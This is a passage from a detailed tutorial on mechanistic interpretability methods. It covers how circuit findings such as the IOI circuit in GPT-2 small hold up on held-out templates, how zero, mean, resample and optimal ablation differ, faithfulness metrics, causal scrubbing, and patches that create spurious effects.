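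To test how far the circuit controls the verb, they copied its activations from the sentence with the other subject number. On new sentences from the same template, the model's preference for the right verb, measured as a difference in log probability, fell from 3.48 to −2.29. Changing the subject itself took it to −3.48. The circuit therefore accounted for 5.77 of a possible 6.96, or 83%. Yao and colleagues then repeated the test on other kinds of sentence and reported each result separately:

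| Test sentences | Share of the shift the circuit produced |
|---|---|
| Same template, new sentences | 83% |
| Same template, new subjects | 82% |
| Same template, new verbs | 85% |
| Subject relative clause before the verb | 89% |
| Object relative clause before the verb | 80% |
| Nothing between subject and verb | 78% |
| Natural sentences from Wikipedia text | 82% |
| Same template, with an adverb before the verb | 42% |

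This is good evidence that the mechanism extends well beyond the template on which the team found it. The table also shows why swapping words is a weak test. New subjects and verbs, the equivalent of new names in IOI, made almost no difference, while a single adverb roughly halved the effect. The team suspects that the neurons that determine the verb form work mainly when the verb directly follows a noun phrase.

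In a second, smaller failure, activations copied from sentences with nothing between subject and verb had only 53% to 59% of the full effect on the other templates. This fits the idea that the model does something different when the subject is the last word it has read, though Yao and colleagues used a model other than GPT-2 small. They also built the circuit partly by hand and don't claim it is complete, since another head carries some of the same information.

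*Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) gives more limited support. Wu and Barez found a 500-edge circuit in GPT-2 small for one randomly selected IOI prompt. They compared it with circuits for what they call paraphrases and with a circuit averaged over 1,000 prompts. All of these circuits shared 66 edges, far more than chance would produce. But the paraphrases were other prompts from the same IOI dataset, so the result shows a common core within the dataset, not robustness to free rewording.

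Wu and Barez also found that a circuit from one IOI prompt sometimes failed to reproduce the model's answer to that prompt, while a circuit from a different prompt succeeded. They attribute this to noise in the scoring and to the fact that it ignores how edges work in combination. Some of the disagreement between two single-prompt circuits may therefore come from the method. This doesn't explain the two groups in GPT-2 small, but it makes a moderately low score hard to interpret when comparing such circuits.

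One way to allow for such noise is to compare paraphrases with repeated samples of the original prompts. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) did this in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, using open models from three families, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, to grade text. When they reworded the instructions and traced the circuits again, the new circuits overlapped the originals about as much as circuits from two halves of the same data overlapped each other. Renaming the prompt's field labels, however, reduced the overlap noticeably.

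Changing the form of the answer had a larger effect. Feldhus and colleagues compared prompts that asked for a rating from 1 to 5 with prompts about the same texts that asked for a category, such as yes or no. In one model and task, only 3 of the 17 heads they analysed belonged to both the rating and category circuits, while 9 were specific to ratings and 5 to categories. They propose that the model forms a judgement in shared components and then uses separate ones to turn it into the requested answer.

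### Why the findings differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from what the researchers measured. The Jaccard index counts every edge equally, regardless of how much it affects the answer. An intervention tests whether a chosen part controls the answer. For two different sentences, the model could use different edges before and after the one head that Yao and colleagues identified, yet depend on that head in both cases. The edge overlap would be low, but the same intervention would work on both sentences.

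The measured overlap between circuits also depends on whether one compares components or edges. Two circuits can contain the same heads but connect them differently, which gives high overlap in components and low overlap in edges. Feldhus and colleagues saw this in two of their larger models, where circuits for different tasks used largely the same components but had less overlap in edges. They think large models have several equivalent routes, so the highest-scoring edges vary even between samples of the same data.

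The studies also differed in what they changed. Rewording an instruction doesn't change the task or the form of the answer. Adding an adverb or using a new answer format changes what the model has to do just before it answers, and those changes did the most visible damage. A few studies of different models can't establish a general rule, but a student choosing new templates should include changes near the end of the prompt.

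### Testing on held-out templates

A held-out template is one that the researcher keeps aside while looking for the circuit and uses only to test the finished explanation. The check takes little extra work:

1. Write the templates before starting and divide them into a discovery set and a held-out set. Keep all versions of a frame together, because swapping the two names does not make it a new frame.
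2. Find the circuit on the discovery set. Fix its components, the ablation method and the score before running any held-out prompt.
3. Test the circuit on every template. For each one, report the full model's score, the circuit's score and the percentage recovered, and state the worst result as well as the average.
4. If comparing the edges of circuits, also compare two random halves of the prompts from one template. Their overlap shows how much agreement to expect when the template has not changed.

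For IOI, a student could start with the seven frames that Wu and colleagues list, using four for discovery and three for testing. Six of the seven are about giving something to someone, so the held-out set should include the seventh, in which two people have a long argument and one afterwards "said to" the other. The student should also add frames with a different structure, such as a clause between the names or an extra phrase before the final "to". The full model must still be able to do the task on the new frames, since otherwise there would be no behaviour for the circuit to reproduce.

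A circuit that fails on a held-out template may still be correct for the sentences on which the student found it. The student can narrow the claim to those sentences or look for the missing components. If they use the held-out template to repair the circuit, that template becomes part of the discovery set, and they need a new template for the next test.

Wu and colleagues suggest defining a task as the set of prompts on which a model uses the same circuit. This could be useful for deciding where an intervention is safe to apply. But it would be a poor way to defend a failed explanation, because any template that didn't fit would count as a different task. The student should therefore write down which prompts the explanation is meant to cover before testing it.

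## Treating zero, mean and resample ablation as interchangeable

The choice of prompts also affects ablation results, because the values that replace a component's output usually come from other prompts unless they are zeros. Zero, mean and resample ablation remove different information, so a head can look essential under one method and nearly useless under another. Students can easily pick whichever method is convenient, since the three differ by only a line or two of code.

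### What replaces the activation

Let a(x) be a component's activation on prompt x, and let D be the reference distribution, the set of prompts that supplies the replacement. The methods are:

| Method | What replaces a(x) | What the drop in score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Everything the component contributes, plus any harm from giving later layers an unfamiliar input |
| Mean | The average of a(x′) over the prompts x′ in D | The information that varies across D |
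| Resample | a(x′) for one prompt x′ from D | The information that varies across D, plus the effect of whatever x′ brings with it |
| Noise | a(x̃), where x̃ is x with random numbers added to the vectors of key words | The information in those words, plus any harm from an unfamiliar input |
| Optimal | The constant c that gives the lowest average loss over D | The information that no fixed value can replace |

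Zero ablation also removes the part of a head's output that is the same for every input. Later layers may depend on that part, because it was there throughout training. Wang and colleagues therefore considered zero an arbitrary value, and they got noisy results when they used it.

Mean ablation keeps whatever is constant across the prompts used to compute the mean. If every prompt contains two names and a gift, the average activation still carries that information. The average can also be a value that the model never produces. For example, if a head's output points one way on half the prompts and the opposite way on the rest, the average is close to zero.

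Resample ablation avoids this by substituting an activation that the model produces on another prompt. But that activation carries information about the other prompt, which may push later layers toward a wrong output.

Resample ablation is activation patching in the opposite direction from the IOI notebook. The notebook copies clean activations into a corrupted run to see what restores the answer, whereas resample ablation copies corrupted activations into a clean run to see what breaks it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that the two directions are not symmetric. Suppose a later head needs signals from both A and B. Ablating either one breaks the behaviour, so ablation finds both. Restoring either one alone does nothing, because the other is still corrupted. If one signal is enough, as with backup heads, restoring finds both A and B,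 but ablating them one at a time finds neither.

Li and Janson (2024) introduced optimal ablation in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. An ablation can hurt the model by deleting information it needs or by inserting misleading information, which they call spoofing. To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, they replace the component's value with a constant trained to keep the ablated model's predictions close to the full model's. No replacement that ignores the current prompt can do less damage on average. Resample ablation, for example, uses many constants drawn at random, and their average damage can't be lower than the damage from the best constant.

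But the best constant can carry any information that is true of every prompt in D. For IOI, it could carry the fact that some name is repeated, so the student would not learn whether the model needs that fact.

### One head with four measured importances

A made-up head shows how far the methods can diverge. On an IOI prompt, it raises the logit difference in three ways, partly through later heads that read its output:

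- by 1 on any text, because later heads rely on the constant part of its output
- by 2 when some name is repeated, because later heads then start looking for the other name
- by 1 for indicating the correct name (this would be −1 if it indicated the wrong one)

The rest of the model adds 1, for a total of 5. Assuming that the effects simply add up, the ablations give:

| Ablation | What the head still adds | Logit difference left | Measured importance |
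|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Mean over prompts with no repeated name | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Mean over the same template, with the two names repeated equally often | 1 + 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Resample from a prompt where the other name is repeated | 1 + 2 − 1 | 3 | 2 |

In the third row, the correct-name effect averages to zero because it is +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half. In the fourth row, the head indicates the wrong name, so the ablation removes the original +1 and adds a −1.

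All four numbers are correct, but each measures something different. The two mean ablations leave 4 and 2, and they differ only in whether the reference prompts repeat a name, so the repetition signal accounts for the difference of 2. A student who ran only one of these ablations and reported "the head's importance" could not learn this.

In this example, resampling at random from the balanced set would leave 5 half the time and 3 the other half, for an average of 4, which is also what mean ablation leaves. In a real network the two can differ considerably because effects don't simply add.

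### The averaging mistake in the IOI project

In early experiments, Wang's team made the mistake in the third row by replacing activations with their mean over IOI prompts from the same template. This made the induction heads and duplicate token heads, which detect the repeated name, seem to have little effect. Every prompt in the set repeated a name, so the means still encoded that there was a repetition, though not which name was repeated. That information was apparently enough for later heads to perform much of their function.

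The three-name ABC prompts fixed this, because they keep the same sentence structure without repeating a name. Wang and colleagues still averaged separately within each template, because the same position might hold a name in one template and a verb in another. Averaging over both would have destroyed grammatical information unrelated to the task.

A student working with one template could easily make a worse version of this mistake. The IOI team found that later heads use both the repeated name's identity and its position to avoid it, but rely more on position. If the repeated name comes first in every prompt of the averaging set, the average also preserves its position. The "ablated" head would then still supply the more useful position information, and the student might well conclude that the head does nothing. Including both name orders in equal numbers in the averaging set prevents this.

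Teaching material doesn't always make the reference set visible. Tsugrii (2025), in *Ablation*, a chapter of online course notes, explains what each method tests and sensibly advises comparing them. But the sample code for mean ablation averages all of one head's numbers, across every position in the input being studied, into a single number, then replaces each of them with that number. The code uses no reference prompts, and the result isn't the mean the chapter defines. A student who copied it would get a plausible drop in score and no error message.

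### Measuring faithfulness in different ways

The choice of replacement matters even more when a student ablates everything outside a circuit. Let F(M) be the full model's average logit difference and F(C) the average that remains when only circuit C is intact. The IOI result was:

faithfulness = F(C) / F(M) = 3.10 / 3.56 = 87%

This looks like a fact about the circuit, but F(C) also depends on what the researcher puts everywhere else. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, studied this dependence in detail. They identified six choices in every such test:

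- how finely to divide the model, for example into layers, heads or neurons
- whether to ablate whole components, single connections or complete paths from input to output
- what value to put in
- which token positions to ablate
- whether to destroy the signal in a clean run or restore it in a corrupted one
- whether to do this to the circuit or to everything else

They then compared seven earlier papers on how models handle tasks such as IOI, gender bias and recalling which sport an athlete plays. No two papers made the same six choices, so their faithfulness scores were not comparable.

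To see how much this matters, Miller and colleagues retested the IOI circuit. The original test had ablated whole heads, position by position, using averages over about seven ABC prompts per template. Varying the test had these effects:

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Resample from ABC prompts instead of averaging over them | Lower |
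| Stop distinguishing the token positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average over more ABC prompts | Higher |
| Use only prompts in which the repeated name comes first | Higher than when it comes second |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

Resampling lowered the score by a statistically clear amount when applied to whole heads, but not when applied to connections. The drop fits with the effect of the averaging set's size. A resampled activation is in effect an average over one prompt, so the score should rise as the set grows from one prompt to seven to a hundred.

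The most awkward result came from ablating connections while respecting token positions. This version tests Wang and colleagues' claim most directly, because they described their circuit in terms of connections and positions. The median score was well above 100%, which means that the isolated circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model does. A circuit at 130% is as far from the model's behaviour as one at 70%, so this result is no better than 87%. Presumably the ablation cut off routes that normally weaken the preference.

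Some of these differences are easier to excuse than others. A researcher who tests a circuit of connections by ablating whole heads can ablate the connections instead. A student can increase the size of the averaging set until the score settles. The order of averaging matters mostly because some prompts have a full-model score near zero, a problem Wu and colleagues also had. The choice between mean and resample ablation has no such fix, because the two measure different things.

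The clearest example is a second circuit, in Pythia-2.8B, for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. When Miller and colleagues mean-ablated the whole model, it named the right sport about a third of the time, which is the rate for guessing. When they resampled everything from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, accuracy fell to 0%, because resampling replaced the information about the original athlete instead of just removing it. The circuit also scored 0% under resampling. Miller and colleagues point out that this does not refute the original study, which aimed to locate where the model recalls the fact and did not claim to have found a full circuit.

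A better formula can remove part of the disagreement. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, subtract the score of the empty circuit, which is the model with everything ablated:

faithfulness = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

Suppose the full model scores 4. Under mean ablation, the empty circuit scores 0 and the circuit scores 3. The simple ratio of the circuit's score to the full model's is then 75%, and so is the new formula, which first subtracts the empty circuit's score from both. Under resample ablation from prompts with the opposite answer, the empty circuit scores −4 and the circuit might score 2. The simple ratio falls to 50%, but the new formula gives 6/8, still 75%, because the circuit recovers the same share of the distance between the empty circuit and the full model. Students should always report the empty circuit's score.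 This takes one extra run, and without it a reader can't tell whether a low ratio comes from a poor circuit or a harsh ablation.

### Two correct circuits for the same network

Miller and colleagues tested whether a model has a single true circuit that the different ablations find more or less accurately. They used networks whose mechanism is known because they were made with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program directly into a transformer's weights.

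One of these networks reads a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of letters so far that are "x". It has a connection from the input to an attention head, which uses the connection only to get the position of each letter. Positions are the same for every string, so resampling from another string leaves this information unchanged, and the connection doesn't count as part of the circuit under resample ablation. It does count under zero ablation, which destroys the position information.

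The zero-ablation circuit and the resampling circuit are both correct for this network, whose weights are all known. The researchers who introduced this test treated the zero-ablation circuit as the truth and used it to grade three automatic search methods that relied on resampling. The methods appeared to make errors. When Miller and colleagues graded them against the resampling circuit instead, and adapted two of them to score connections, all three scored perfectly.

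They conclude that a set of prompts defines a task only once the researcher also specifies the ablation. For IOI, they suggest using zero ablation to include the components that make the model output a name at all, and mean ablation to find only those that determine which name is correct.

The advice about zero ablation seems less sound than the rest. Zeroing a head removes its effect on whether the model outputs a name, but it can also disrupt the model in ways unrelated to names, and the score doesn't separate the two. Replacing the head's output with its average over ordinary text, where the next word is usually not a name, would test the same claim with less risk of disruption. Gao and colleagues did something similar with their sparse models, replacing each ablated node with its average over the Python code used for training.

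### Choosing the corrupted prompt

Resampling needs a second prompt, and the difference between the two prompts determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda set this out for IOI. For the usual sentence about the store, some of the options are:

| Names in the corrupted prompt | What the experiment traces |
|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | The answer's identity and its position |
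| Mary and John … Mary | The answer's identity only, because its position stays the same |
| John and Mary … Alice | Features of the IOI setting, such as whether a name is repeated |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All the components that matter for the task |

They recommend small changes to the prompt when exploring, since these narrow down what each component does, and broad changes when confirming a finished circuit. The IOI notebook uses small changes throughout, which is a good choice for exploration. But these changes can't show which parts of the model detect that a name is repeated, because both prompts repeat a name.

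Zhang and Nanda (2023) found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that the choice of which names to corrupt can hide central parts of a known circuit. When they corrupted the second "John", most of their tests missed at least two of the three name mover heads. When they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost every variant found all three. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" alters which name is the answer but leaves the same two names available to copy. Replacing the first two names changes the names available to copy, which makes the heads that copy them easier to detect.

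Zhang and Nanda also compared replacing a name with adding noise to it, and found that noise did more than remove information. On clean prompts, the name movers give an average of 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. After a name replacement, the heads kept this pattern with the two names' roles switched. Under noise, they gave the two names similar attention, 0.26 and 0.21. Zhang and Nanda then restored the S-inhibition heads, which influence where the name movers attend. This recovered the full score after a name replacement (1.04) but only about half of it under noise (0.49). They call the evidence tentative, but it suggests that noise had disturbed the name movers in ways largely unrelated to the task. They recommend replacing words with similar ones whenever possible.

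The usual advice is to resample from a closely matched prompt, but resampling alone can miss components that the algorithm needs. Gao and colleagues studied a task in which the model must tell whether a variable holds a set or a string. The two prompts in each pair use the same variable name, so resampling leaves untouched every component that copies the name to where the model needs it, even though this copying is essential to the algorithm. In early experiments, the team found that resampling made good scores much easier to get but produced circuits they considered unsatisfying. Replacing activations with their averages over the training data produced much more complete circuits.

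Both recommendations are reasonable because they serve different claims. A matched pair is good for finding which part of a model distinguishes John from Mary. It is a poor test of whether a circuit contains everything the model needs, because activations swapped in from the second prompt still carry whatever the two prompts share. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their own test, which sets unimportant parts to their average values, is also weaker than it could be. Causal scrubbing is stricter because it requires a circuit to keep working when those parts take any of their normal values, and this was much harder to achieve with their circuits.

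### What later benchmarks standardised

Mueller and colleagues went furthest towards a common procedure. Their benchmark supplies a fixed counterfactual, which is a matched corrupted prompt, for every example, so two research groups can no longer get different scores by resampling from different places. It uses the logit difference and the normalised formula above, and it tests circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. Plotting faithfulness against size gives a curve, which the benchmark summarises with two numbers:

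- the area under the curve, where higher is better, for finding parts that help the model do the task
- the area between the curve and 100%, where lower is better, for reproducing what the model does, including its mistakes

A circuit that scores 140% does better on task performance but worse on how closely it matches the full model. Using both measures deals with the odd result that Miller and colleagues found, because a researcher has to say whether the aim is good performance or a close match.

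Other researchers soon took up the scheme. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the report of an open competition to find circuits, uses both numbers. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) also uses both, but argues that the second penalizes a method for correctly finding components that hurt performance, because including them in the circuit lowers faithfulness. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), every method in the benchmark comparison uses resampling from the supplied counterfactuals.

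Using the same counterfactual for every method makes the methods comparable, but it doesn't make that counterfactual the correct one. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of counterfactual largely defines the task. If the corrupted prompt contains a random new name, the circuit has to rank Mary above that name, which is a different task from ranking Mary above John. A student whose circuit scores well has shown only that it performs the benchmark's version of the task.

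Outside benchmarks, researchers still choose which ablation to use and often don't state their choice. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, list the ablation and the reference distribution among the decisions in any circuit analysis, and note that papers often leave some of these decisions implicit. They varied other choices in their own experiments and found similarly fragile results. For instance, two models seemed to share most of their important attention heads, but the overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke ties between equally scored heads at random. They end by proposing a reporting practice, which suggests that methods may still vary from paper to paper.

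Software can at least make the choice explicit. The documentation for *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying the models that score answers during training, includes a table showing when to use each direction of patching. It recommends zero ablation only when there is no suitable second prompt, and warns that the result is outside the model's normal range by construction.

### Whether the methods agree on the largest components

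A practical student might reply that none of this matters much for finding the important heads, because a head that really matters will show up under any method. Li and Janson provide the best evidence for this view. They ablated each attention head and MLP layer of GPT-2 small on IOI and measured how far the model's predictions moved. They then compared each method's ranking with the ranking from matched resampling, in which three unrelated names replaced the originals:

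| Method | Rank correlation with matched resampling | Damage relative to optimal ablation, median component |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.59 | About 9 times |
| Mean over IOI prompts | 0.83 | About 3 times |
| Mean over three-name prompts | 0.83 | About 3 times |
| Resample from random IOI prompts | 0.83 | About 6 times |
| Optimal | 0.91 | 1 |

A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings. Apart from zero ablation, the methods produce quite similar rankings, so the reply is partly right. But the sizes of the effects differ. For a typical component, zero ablation does about nine times as much damage as replacing the output with the best constant, so a statement like "removing this head lowers the logit by two" means very little unless it names the method.

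Agreement on the ranking is also weaker evidence than it looks. The two mean ablations in the table correlate equally well with matched resampling, yet one averages over IOI prompts, as Wang's team did when they overlooked the duplicate token and induction heads. A rank correlation gives all 156 heads and MLP layers equal weight, although the student cares mostly about the top ten or so. A method can therefore misplace the few heads that detect repetition and still score well.

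Zhang and Nanda looked at the top directly. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, and checked 13 heads in the main classes of the IOI circuit. Scoring by the probability of the right name, replacing a name and adding noise each detected six of the 13, but not the same six:

| Class of head | Found by replacing a name | Found by adding noise |
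|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Duplicate token heads | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| S-inhibition heads | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Negative name movers | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Induction heads | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Every head that either method detected was in the published circuit, which again supports the practical student's view that a large effect is usually a real lead. But noise made one head that signals repetition look harmful, although the earlier evidence shows that it helps. A student who treated either column as a list of the important heads would miss more than half of them.

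Any reasonable ablation method, preferably not zero ablation, is good enough for a quick shortlist of heads to investigate. It becomes a problem when the student uses the same numbers to dismiss a head, to state how much it matters or to claim that a circuit is complete. This evidence comes from one task in one small model, and agreement between the methods could be better or worse on other tasks or models.

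### Matching the ablation to the claim

The remedy is to write down the claim before choosing the method. "This head is important" is too vague to test, because it doesn't say what the head is important for. More specific claims usually suggest their own replacement:

| Claim | Suitable replacement |
|---|---|
| The head carries which name is repeated | Its value on a matched prompt where the other name is repeated |
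| The head carries the fact that some name is repeated | Its mean over three-name prompts, compared with its mean over balanced two-name prompts |
| The circuit contains everything that picks the right name | For all other parts, their mean over three-name prompts from the same templates |
| The circuit also contains what makes the model output a name | For all other parts, their mean over ordinary text |

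The student should then repeat the test with at least one other replacement, preferably one that keeps some information the first removed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ablating a head lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 2.0 with the three-name mean but only to 3.3 with the balanced two-name mean. The head then probably contributes mainly information that a name was repeated, and little about which name it was. A student who ran only one of these ablations would have called the head important or unimportant and missed what it does.

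The write-up needs enough detail for someone else to get the same number. It should include the six choices that Miller and colleagues list, the reference prompts and how many there were, the balance of name orders, the order of averaging and the empty circuit's score. If two reasonable ablations disagree and the student can't explain why, it is more honest to report the range. For the IOI circuit, that would have meant reporting 87% alongside a median above 100%.

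## Stopping when an explanation fits the results

A circuit can score well under a carefully chosen ablation and still be the wrong explanation, because a different explanation might have scored just as well. Students working through the IOI notebook have little reason to look for another explanation, and they stop once their groups of heads match the published diagram. Wang and colleagues had no such diagram, so at the same point they still had to work out what else could have produced their results.

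An explanation that matches the published account is weak evidence that a student has analysed the model at all. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the IOI circuit step by step, with numbered heads, and wrongly credits the work to Anthropic. The answer refers to "canonical heads" from earlier work and tutorials, so it seems to be recited from the literature.

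In his guide for newcomers, Nanda distinguishes feeling convinced from being right, and observes that novices gain conviction before they learn to discard bad ideas. He advises them to treat every result as false until proven otherwise, and to be most suspicious of exciting ones. Exercises with known answers are probably poor practice for this. The student becomes convinced, checks the solution and turns out to be right, because someone else has already ruled out the wrong answers.

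### Two rules that agree on the usual prompts

*Interpretability in the Wild* defines the IOI task as predicting the name that isn't the subject of the last clause, meaning the person who isn't giving. The algorithm it attributes to the circuit finds all the names, removes any that are repeated and outputs the one that is left. Unlike the first rule, this one requires no grasp of who is giving, only noticing a repeat. Both rules give "Mary" for "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". They agree on every prompt from the usual templates, so running more of those prompts can't show which rule the model follows.

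Wang and colleagues separated the rules by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and John's gift. Mary is still the person who isn't giving, but both names now appear twice. They also tried a version in which the added sentence mentions John instead, in case any extra sentence hurt the model's performance.

| Prompts | Name that appears once | Person who is not the giver | Average logit difference | Model prefers the wrong name |
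|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Mary | Mary | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| John mentioned again | Mary | Mary | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| Mary mentioned again | No answer | Mary | 1.23 | 23.4% |

The team believed that the model relies on detecting repeats, so they predicted which change would cause trouble and tried it. The prediction could have failed, since a model that tracked the giver would have had no trouble with another mention of Mary. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these prompts without the circuit, and one of them thought of the prompts in only about an hour. That limits how useful the circuit was, but the test was still fair.

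The result doesn't fully fit the "appears once" rule either. If the model followed only that rule, it would have no basis for choosing between two names that each appear twice, and the logit difference should average about zero. But the model preferred "Mary" on more than three-quarters of the prompts, so something else must favour that name. The team did not work out what it was. They noticed that the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", a pattern that never arises in the prompts on which they found the circuit. A careful student would report that the giver rule alone is wrong and that the repetition rule is incomplete.

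### Two circuits with similar scores

Rival explanations can also differ in which heads they include. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a simpler one that left out the backup and negative name movers. With everything outside the circuit ablated, the simpler circuit matched the full model's score about as well as the published one did, so faithfulness did not favor either one.

To see how this happens, imagine a model with two identical parts, either of which can do the task alone. A circuit that contains only one of them is perfectly faithful and leaves out half the mechanism. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness. They removed the same set of heads, K, from the circuit and from the full model, and compared what was left:

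incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

F is again the average logit difference, C the circuit and M the full model. In the imaginary model, removing the circuit's only part leaves the circuit empty, while the full model still works using the other part. The simpler IOI circuit failed in the same way. When the team removed whole classes of heads or random sets of heads, the full model often did much better than the circuit.

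The published circuit passed both of those versions. The team then searched for the most damaging set, adding one head at a time to widen the gap as much as possible. The gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference (the match with the 87% faithfulness score is a coincidence). The faithfulness score alone would not have revealed this failure. The simpler circuit did about equally badly on this version. Most of the damaging sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious meaning, and the team left them for later work.

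### Causal scrubbing

Faithfulness and completeness test whether the right heads are in the circuit, but not whether each head does what the explanation claims. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced a method that tests both at once. An explanation implies that many activations are interchangeable, and the method relies on this. If a head registers only whether a name is repeated, its output on one prompt with a repeated name should work just as well on any other such prompt.

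Suppose a network receives three numbers and reports whether the first or the second is above 3. The proposed explanation is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second and a later part combines the two results. Part C and the third number supposedly don't matter. To test this on the input (5, 6, 7):

1. Replace A's activation with its value on another input whose first number is above 3, such as (8, 0, 4).
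2. Replace B's activation with its value on an input whose second number is above 3, such as (1, 9, 2).
3. Replace C's activation with its value on any input at all.
4. Go one step further back. According to the explanation, A uses only the first number, so let it keep the 8 but give it the second and third numbers from another random input. Do the equivalent for B.
5. Run the rest of the network with all these replacements in place, and score its output against the right answer for (5, 6, 7).
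6. Repeat this for many inputs and compare the average score with the ordinary network's.

The network now works with fragments of many inputs, which share only the properties that matter according to the explanation. It should still perform almost as well if the explanation is correct. If the explanation misses something the network relies on, one of the replacements will probably remove it and hurt performance.

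Redwood's team tried the method on a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. Their basic claim was that three heads carry the necessary information, such as whether there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. When they added details of how one or the other of these signals arises, the explanations recovered 88% and 84% of the performance. Adding both sets of details recovered only 72%. More specific claims permit more replacements, so they are harder to satisfy. A vague explanation can therefore score higher than a detailed one without being any closer to the truth.

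Most students start with an exercise on induction heads. In a two-layer model, the usual explanation of these heads recovered only 35% of the performance on web text where induction is likely to help. The score rose to 86% after the team allowed the head to match three consecutive tokens instead of one and let information reach it by more routes. A student who tests the usual explanation on repeated random tokens sees it fit very well, and doesn't find out how much it misses on ordinary text.

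An IOI co-author later tested the published circuit with causal scrubbing and posted the results. The looser version of the hypothesis specified the circuit's heads, their token positions and the connections between them, but let the MLP layers along those connections work normally. It preserved 50% (±57) of the logit difference. The stricter version allowed only direct connections between the circuit's heads, apart from some early MLP processing of the names, and preserved 22% (±64).

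The figures after ± are standard deviations, which measure how far individual results spread rather than how uncertain the average is. With 400 results, for example, a standard deviation of 57 points would mean the standard error of the average was only about 3 points. If the results roughly follow a bell curve, 50% ± 57 means about a fifth fall below zero, where the scrubbed model prefers the wrong name, and another fifth exceed the full model's average. At 22% ± 64, more than a third fall below zero. Some of this spread would remain even with a perfect explanation, because the full model's logit difference varies from prompt to prompt by about 40% of its average.

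These results don't contradict the 87% faithfulness score, which came from a test that left everything inside the circuit intact. They show that the account of what passes between the heads is considerably less accurate than the list of heads, though it is hard to say by how much. A few months after the method came out, one of its developers wrote of such percentages, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." He thought they were too low for the explanations to be obviously fine, but could not say whether "partially correct" meant nearly right or nearly useless.

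The method also can't separate two properties that always occur together in the data. On the usual IOI prompts, the name that appears once is always the person who isn't giving, so swapping activations between those prompts can't distinguish the two rules. That requires new prompts, such as the ones with the extra sentence about Mary. An explanation can even score higher when it leaves out components that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers.

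### Patches that create the effect they seem to find

An intervention that changes the model's answer in exactly the predicted way looks like stronger evidence than a score. It can mislead too, especially when researchers patch something smaller than a whole component. Many think that a model stores a feature, such as which name comes first, as a direction in a component's activation. To test a direction v, they copy only the activation's position along v from prompt A into prompt B:

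patched activation = activation on B + (A's position along v − B's position along v) × v

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this can work even when the model doesn't normally use v. In the simplest case, the activation has just two numbers. Suppose the first is 1 when John is named first and −1 when Mary is, but no later layer reads it. The second is 0 on every ordinary prompt, but later layers read it, and a value of 1 would change the answer. Prompt A, with John first, gives (1, 0), and prompt B, with Mary first, gives (−1, 0).

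Now patch along the diagonal, v = (0.71, 0.71). A's position along v is 0.71 and B's is −0.71, a difference of 1.41. Multiplying this by v gives (1, 1), and adding that to B's activation gives (0, 1). The patch has switched on the second number, which was the same on both prompts:

| What the patch copies from A into B | Patched activation | Does the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| First number only | (1, 0) | No |
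| Second number only | (−1, 0) | No |
| Position along the diagonal | (0, 1) | Yes |
| Both numbers | (1, 0) | No |

The first number supplied the information and the second supplied the effect, and the model never connects them, but a student who tried only the diagonal would conclude that the diagonal carries the order of the names. As the last row suggests, the student could easily check this by patching the whole component. If that does nothing while patching one direction inside it has a large effect, the direction is suspect. The check isn't conclusive, because two genuine signals in one component could cancel each other out, though Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely to be common.

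"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" describes a case in which patching gave a misleading picture of how GPT-2 small performs the indirect object identification (IOI) task. It used distributed alignment search, a standard method that trains a direction until patching it has the desired effect. In one MLP layer, the method produced a direction that seemed to carry the position of the names, although that layer contributes almost nothing to the circuit. In the residual stream, at a place where the earlier circuit analysis suggested the information should be, it found a direction that passed further tests of its role. The method can therefore find real features, but a successful patch isn't enough to show that it has found one.

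Wu and colleagues (a different Wu from the study of templates) objected to part of this argument in a 2024 reply. According to *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), Wu's group accepts that a patch may rely on a part of the activation that later layers don't use, but denies that this makes the result false, because a genuine feature need not line up neatly with what the next layer uses. If the activations in the two-number example were (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the diagonal would be a real feature because the model itself changes both numbers together, even though later layers still don't use the first one.

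The objection seems right, but it only narrows the problem. In this second case, patching the whole component would also change the answer, because the number that later layers read does differ between the prompts. The important question is whether the model makes the connection without the patch.

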